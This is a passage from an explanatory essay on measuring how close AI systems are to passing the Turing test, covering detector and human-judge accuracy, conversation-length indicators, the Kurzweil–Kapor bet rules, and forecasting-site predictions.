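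Liu's method of turning accuracy into evidence implies that the people extracted about 0.18 nats from a game and GPTZero about 2.1. The people therefore gathered evidence nearly twelve times more slowly than GPTZero. Their true slowdown was probably larger, because GPTZero is not an ideal detector.

However, the games with a persona don't fit the idea of a slow judge, because a slow judge would still move towards the truth and these judges moved away from it. People were right only 39.9 percent of the time in those games, compared with 68.5 percent when the machine had no persona. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.8 to 59.0 percent, while GPTZero's stayed about the same. GPTZero identified ELIZA in only 59 percent of games, because it was built to detect language models and ELIZA does not write like one. The two language models identified ELIZA every time.

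Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, separate the evidence in a text from a judge's use of it. They collected short written answers to stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding, and asked more than 3,800 people to tell the human answer from a GPT model's. A simple statistical program looked only at features such as length, typing errors and punctuation:

- It separated people's answers from GPT-4's with 98.3 percent accuracy.
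- It separated people's answers from GPT-5's with 92.5 percent accuracy.

People also found GPT-5 harder to recognise than GPT-4, and with GPT-5 they did only modestly better than guessing. GPT-5 was a much better judge than they were. When GPT-4 had to pick the human answer, it tended to pick its own.

The accuracy of such a program has some of the properties an advance indicator needs. It can be measured while machines are still easy to recognise, and the human value is 50 percent, because no program can beat guessing when there is no difference to find. The fall from 98.3 to 92.5 percent brings accuracy closer to that value. But a program that counts commas may be measuring something largely unrelated to conversation. A developer could lower its accuracy by adding typing errors, and a model that explains everything clearly in tidy sentences would score badly on it.

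These results also support Barnett and Besiroglu's description of their method as an upper bound. Under the corrected scaling law, Llama 3.1 405B has a gap of about 0.075 nats, so an ideal judge should need about 30 tokens to recognise it. But Jones and Bergen's judges still took it for the human more often than not after 15 minutes.

### How long does the machine last?

A more direct indicator is how long a conversation must run before judges do better than chance at telling the machine from a person. It requires no assumptions about entropy, and researchers can measure it even for a machine that passes as human for only a minute.

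If evidence built up steadily, judges should identify machines more accurately in longer conversations. A judge who is right 60 percent of the time after five minutes would be right about 77 percent of the time after fifteen. Experiments have not shown this pattern. Hager and colleagues found no simple relation between conversation length and the accuracy of people or programs. *Human or Machine?* reports no significant trend with length in spoken dialogues. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), which used written group discussions, found no significant difference between models in how length affected their success.

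Most of these comparisons can't settle the question, because nobody assigned conversation lengths at random. A judge who spots the machine at once may stop early, which would put the easiest cases among the short conversations. Hager and colleagues also had few very long conversations and a different mix of machines at each length. Judges may also get most of their evidence from a machine's style, which they see in the first few messages, in which case twenty more messages in the same style would add little.

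A better experiment would assign each pair a conversation length, from one minute to several hours, and keep the machine's instructions the same throughout. The researchers could report the length at which judges are right, say, 75 percent of the time. They would have to repeat the experiment with new judges as people get used to each generation of machines. The result would also depend on the machine chosen. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people distinguished programs from people with 72 percent accuracy, partly because the programs wrote much longer messages than people did.

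This indicator has no human benchmark, because a real person could keep talking indefinitely without turning out to be a machine. Someone has to decide how long a conversation is long enough, and Kurzweil and Kapor chose two hours.

### A bet and some forecasts

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules of the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes the test by the end of 2029, and Kapor wins if none does. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). The Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, will give the proceeds to a charity that the winner chooses.

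Three judges each interview one computer and three people, by text, for two hours apiece. That makes 24 hours of interviews. A committee with one member for each side and a third whom those two select picks the judges and the people, who must be strangers to the judges. All four candidates may invent their life stories. To pass, the computer has to meet both of these requirements:

- At least two of the three judges say that it is human.
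- When the judges rank the candidates from least to most human, its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

The ranking is the harder part. If the judges could not tell the computer from the people, it would be as likely as any of them to rank near the bottom. It would pass more often than not because ties count in its favour, but it could easily fail through bad luck. A session includes at least three such trials, and the general rules do not specify how many the computer must pass. They also do not require the judges to be experts, so the committee's choice of judges could decide the result.

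Barnett, one of the inventors of the Direct Approach, had put this bet to the users of the forecasting site Metaculus several years earlier. On 30 October 2025, the 525 forecasters answering the question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), gave Kurzweil's side an 85 percent chance. Traders on another site, Manifold, were less confident, giving him a 60 percent chance in July 2025 in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* That market pays out only on an announcement by the Long Now Foundation, so its traders also had to consider whether the committee would organise the test and agree on the result.

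Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) asks about a similar test in which all the human participants try to stop the machine from passing. At least half the judges must rate it more human than at least a fifth of the people it competes with. The median forecast moved slightly later during 2025:

| Date of the forecast | Median date for passing | Forecasters |
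|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | 4 December 2028 | 171 |
| 19 September 2025 | 11 April 2029 | 174 |
| 17 October 2025 | 10 May 2029 | 175 |

Jones and Bergen announced their first results between the first two of these dates, so the forecasters evidently did not take success in a five-minute test as a sign that a machine would soon pass the long one. They were also very uncertain. In October 2025, the middle half of their forecast ran from November 2026 to October 2033.

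Another Metaculus question, about the first "weakly general" AI system, has four requirements, one of which is a Turing test like the one for the Loebner Prize's $25,000 award. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls this the hardest of the four, because it is the only one in which people actively try to make the machine fail. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed a median forecast of 23 August 2028 for that system, from about 1,800 forecasters. That date is for meeting all four requirements, so it is weak evidence of when a machine might pass the Turing test alone.

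These forecasts combine many people's judgments about research, money and the wording of rules, and nobody can check the dates until they arrive. Even then, people may disagree about the result. Kurzweil did not claim to have won after Eugene Goostman's supposed success in 2014, and he expected a long period of dubious announcements that a machine had passed.
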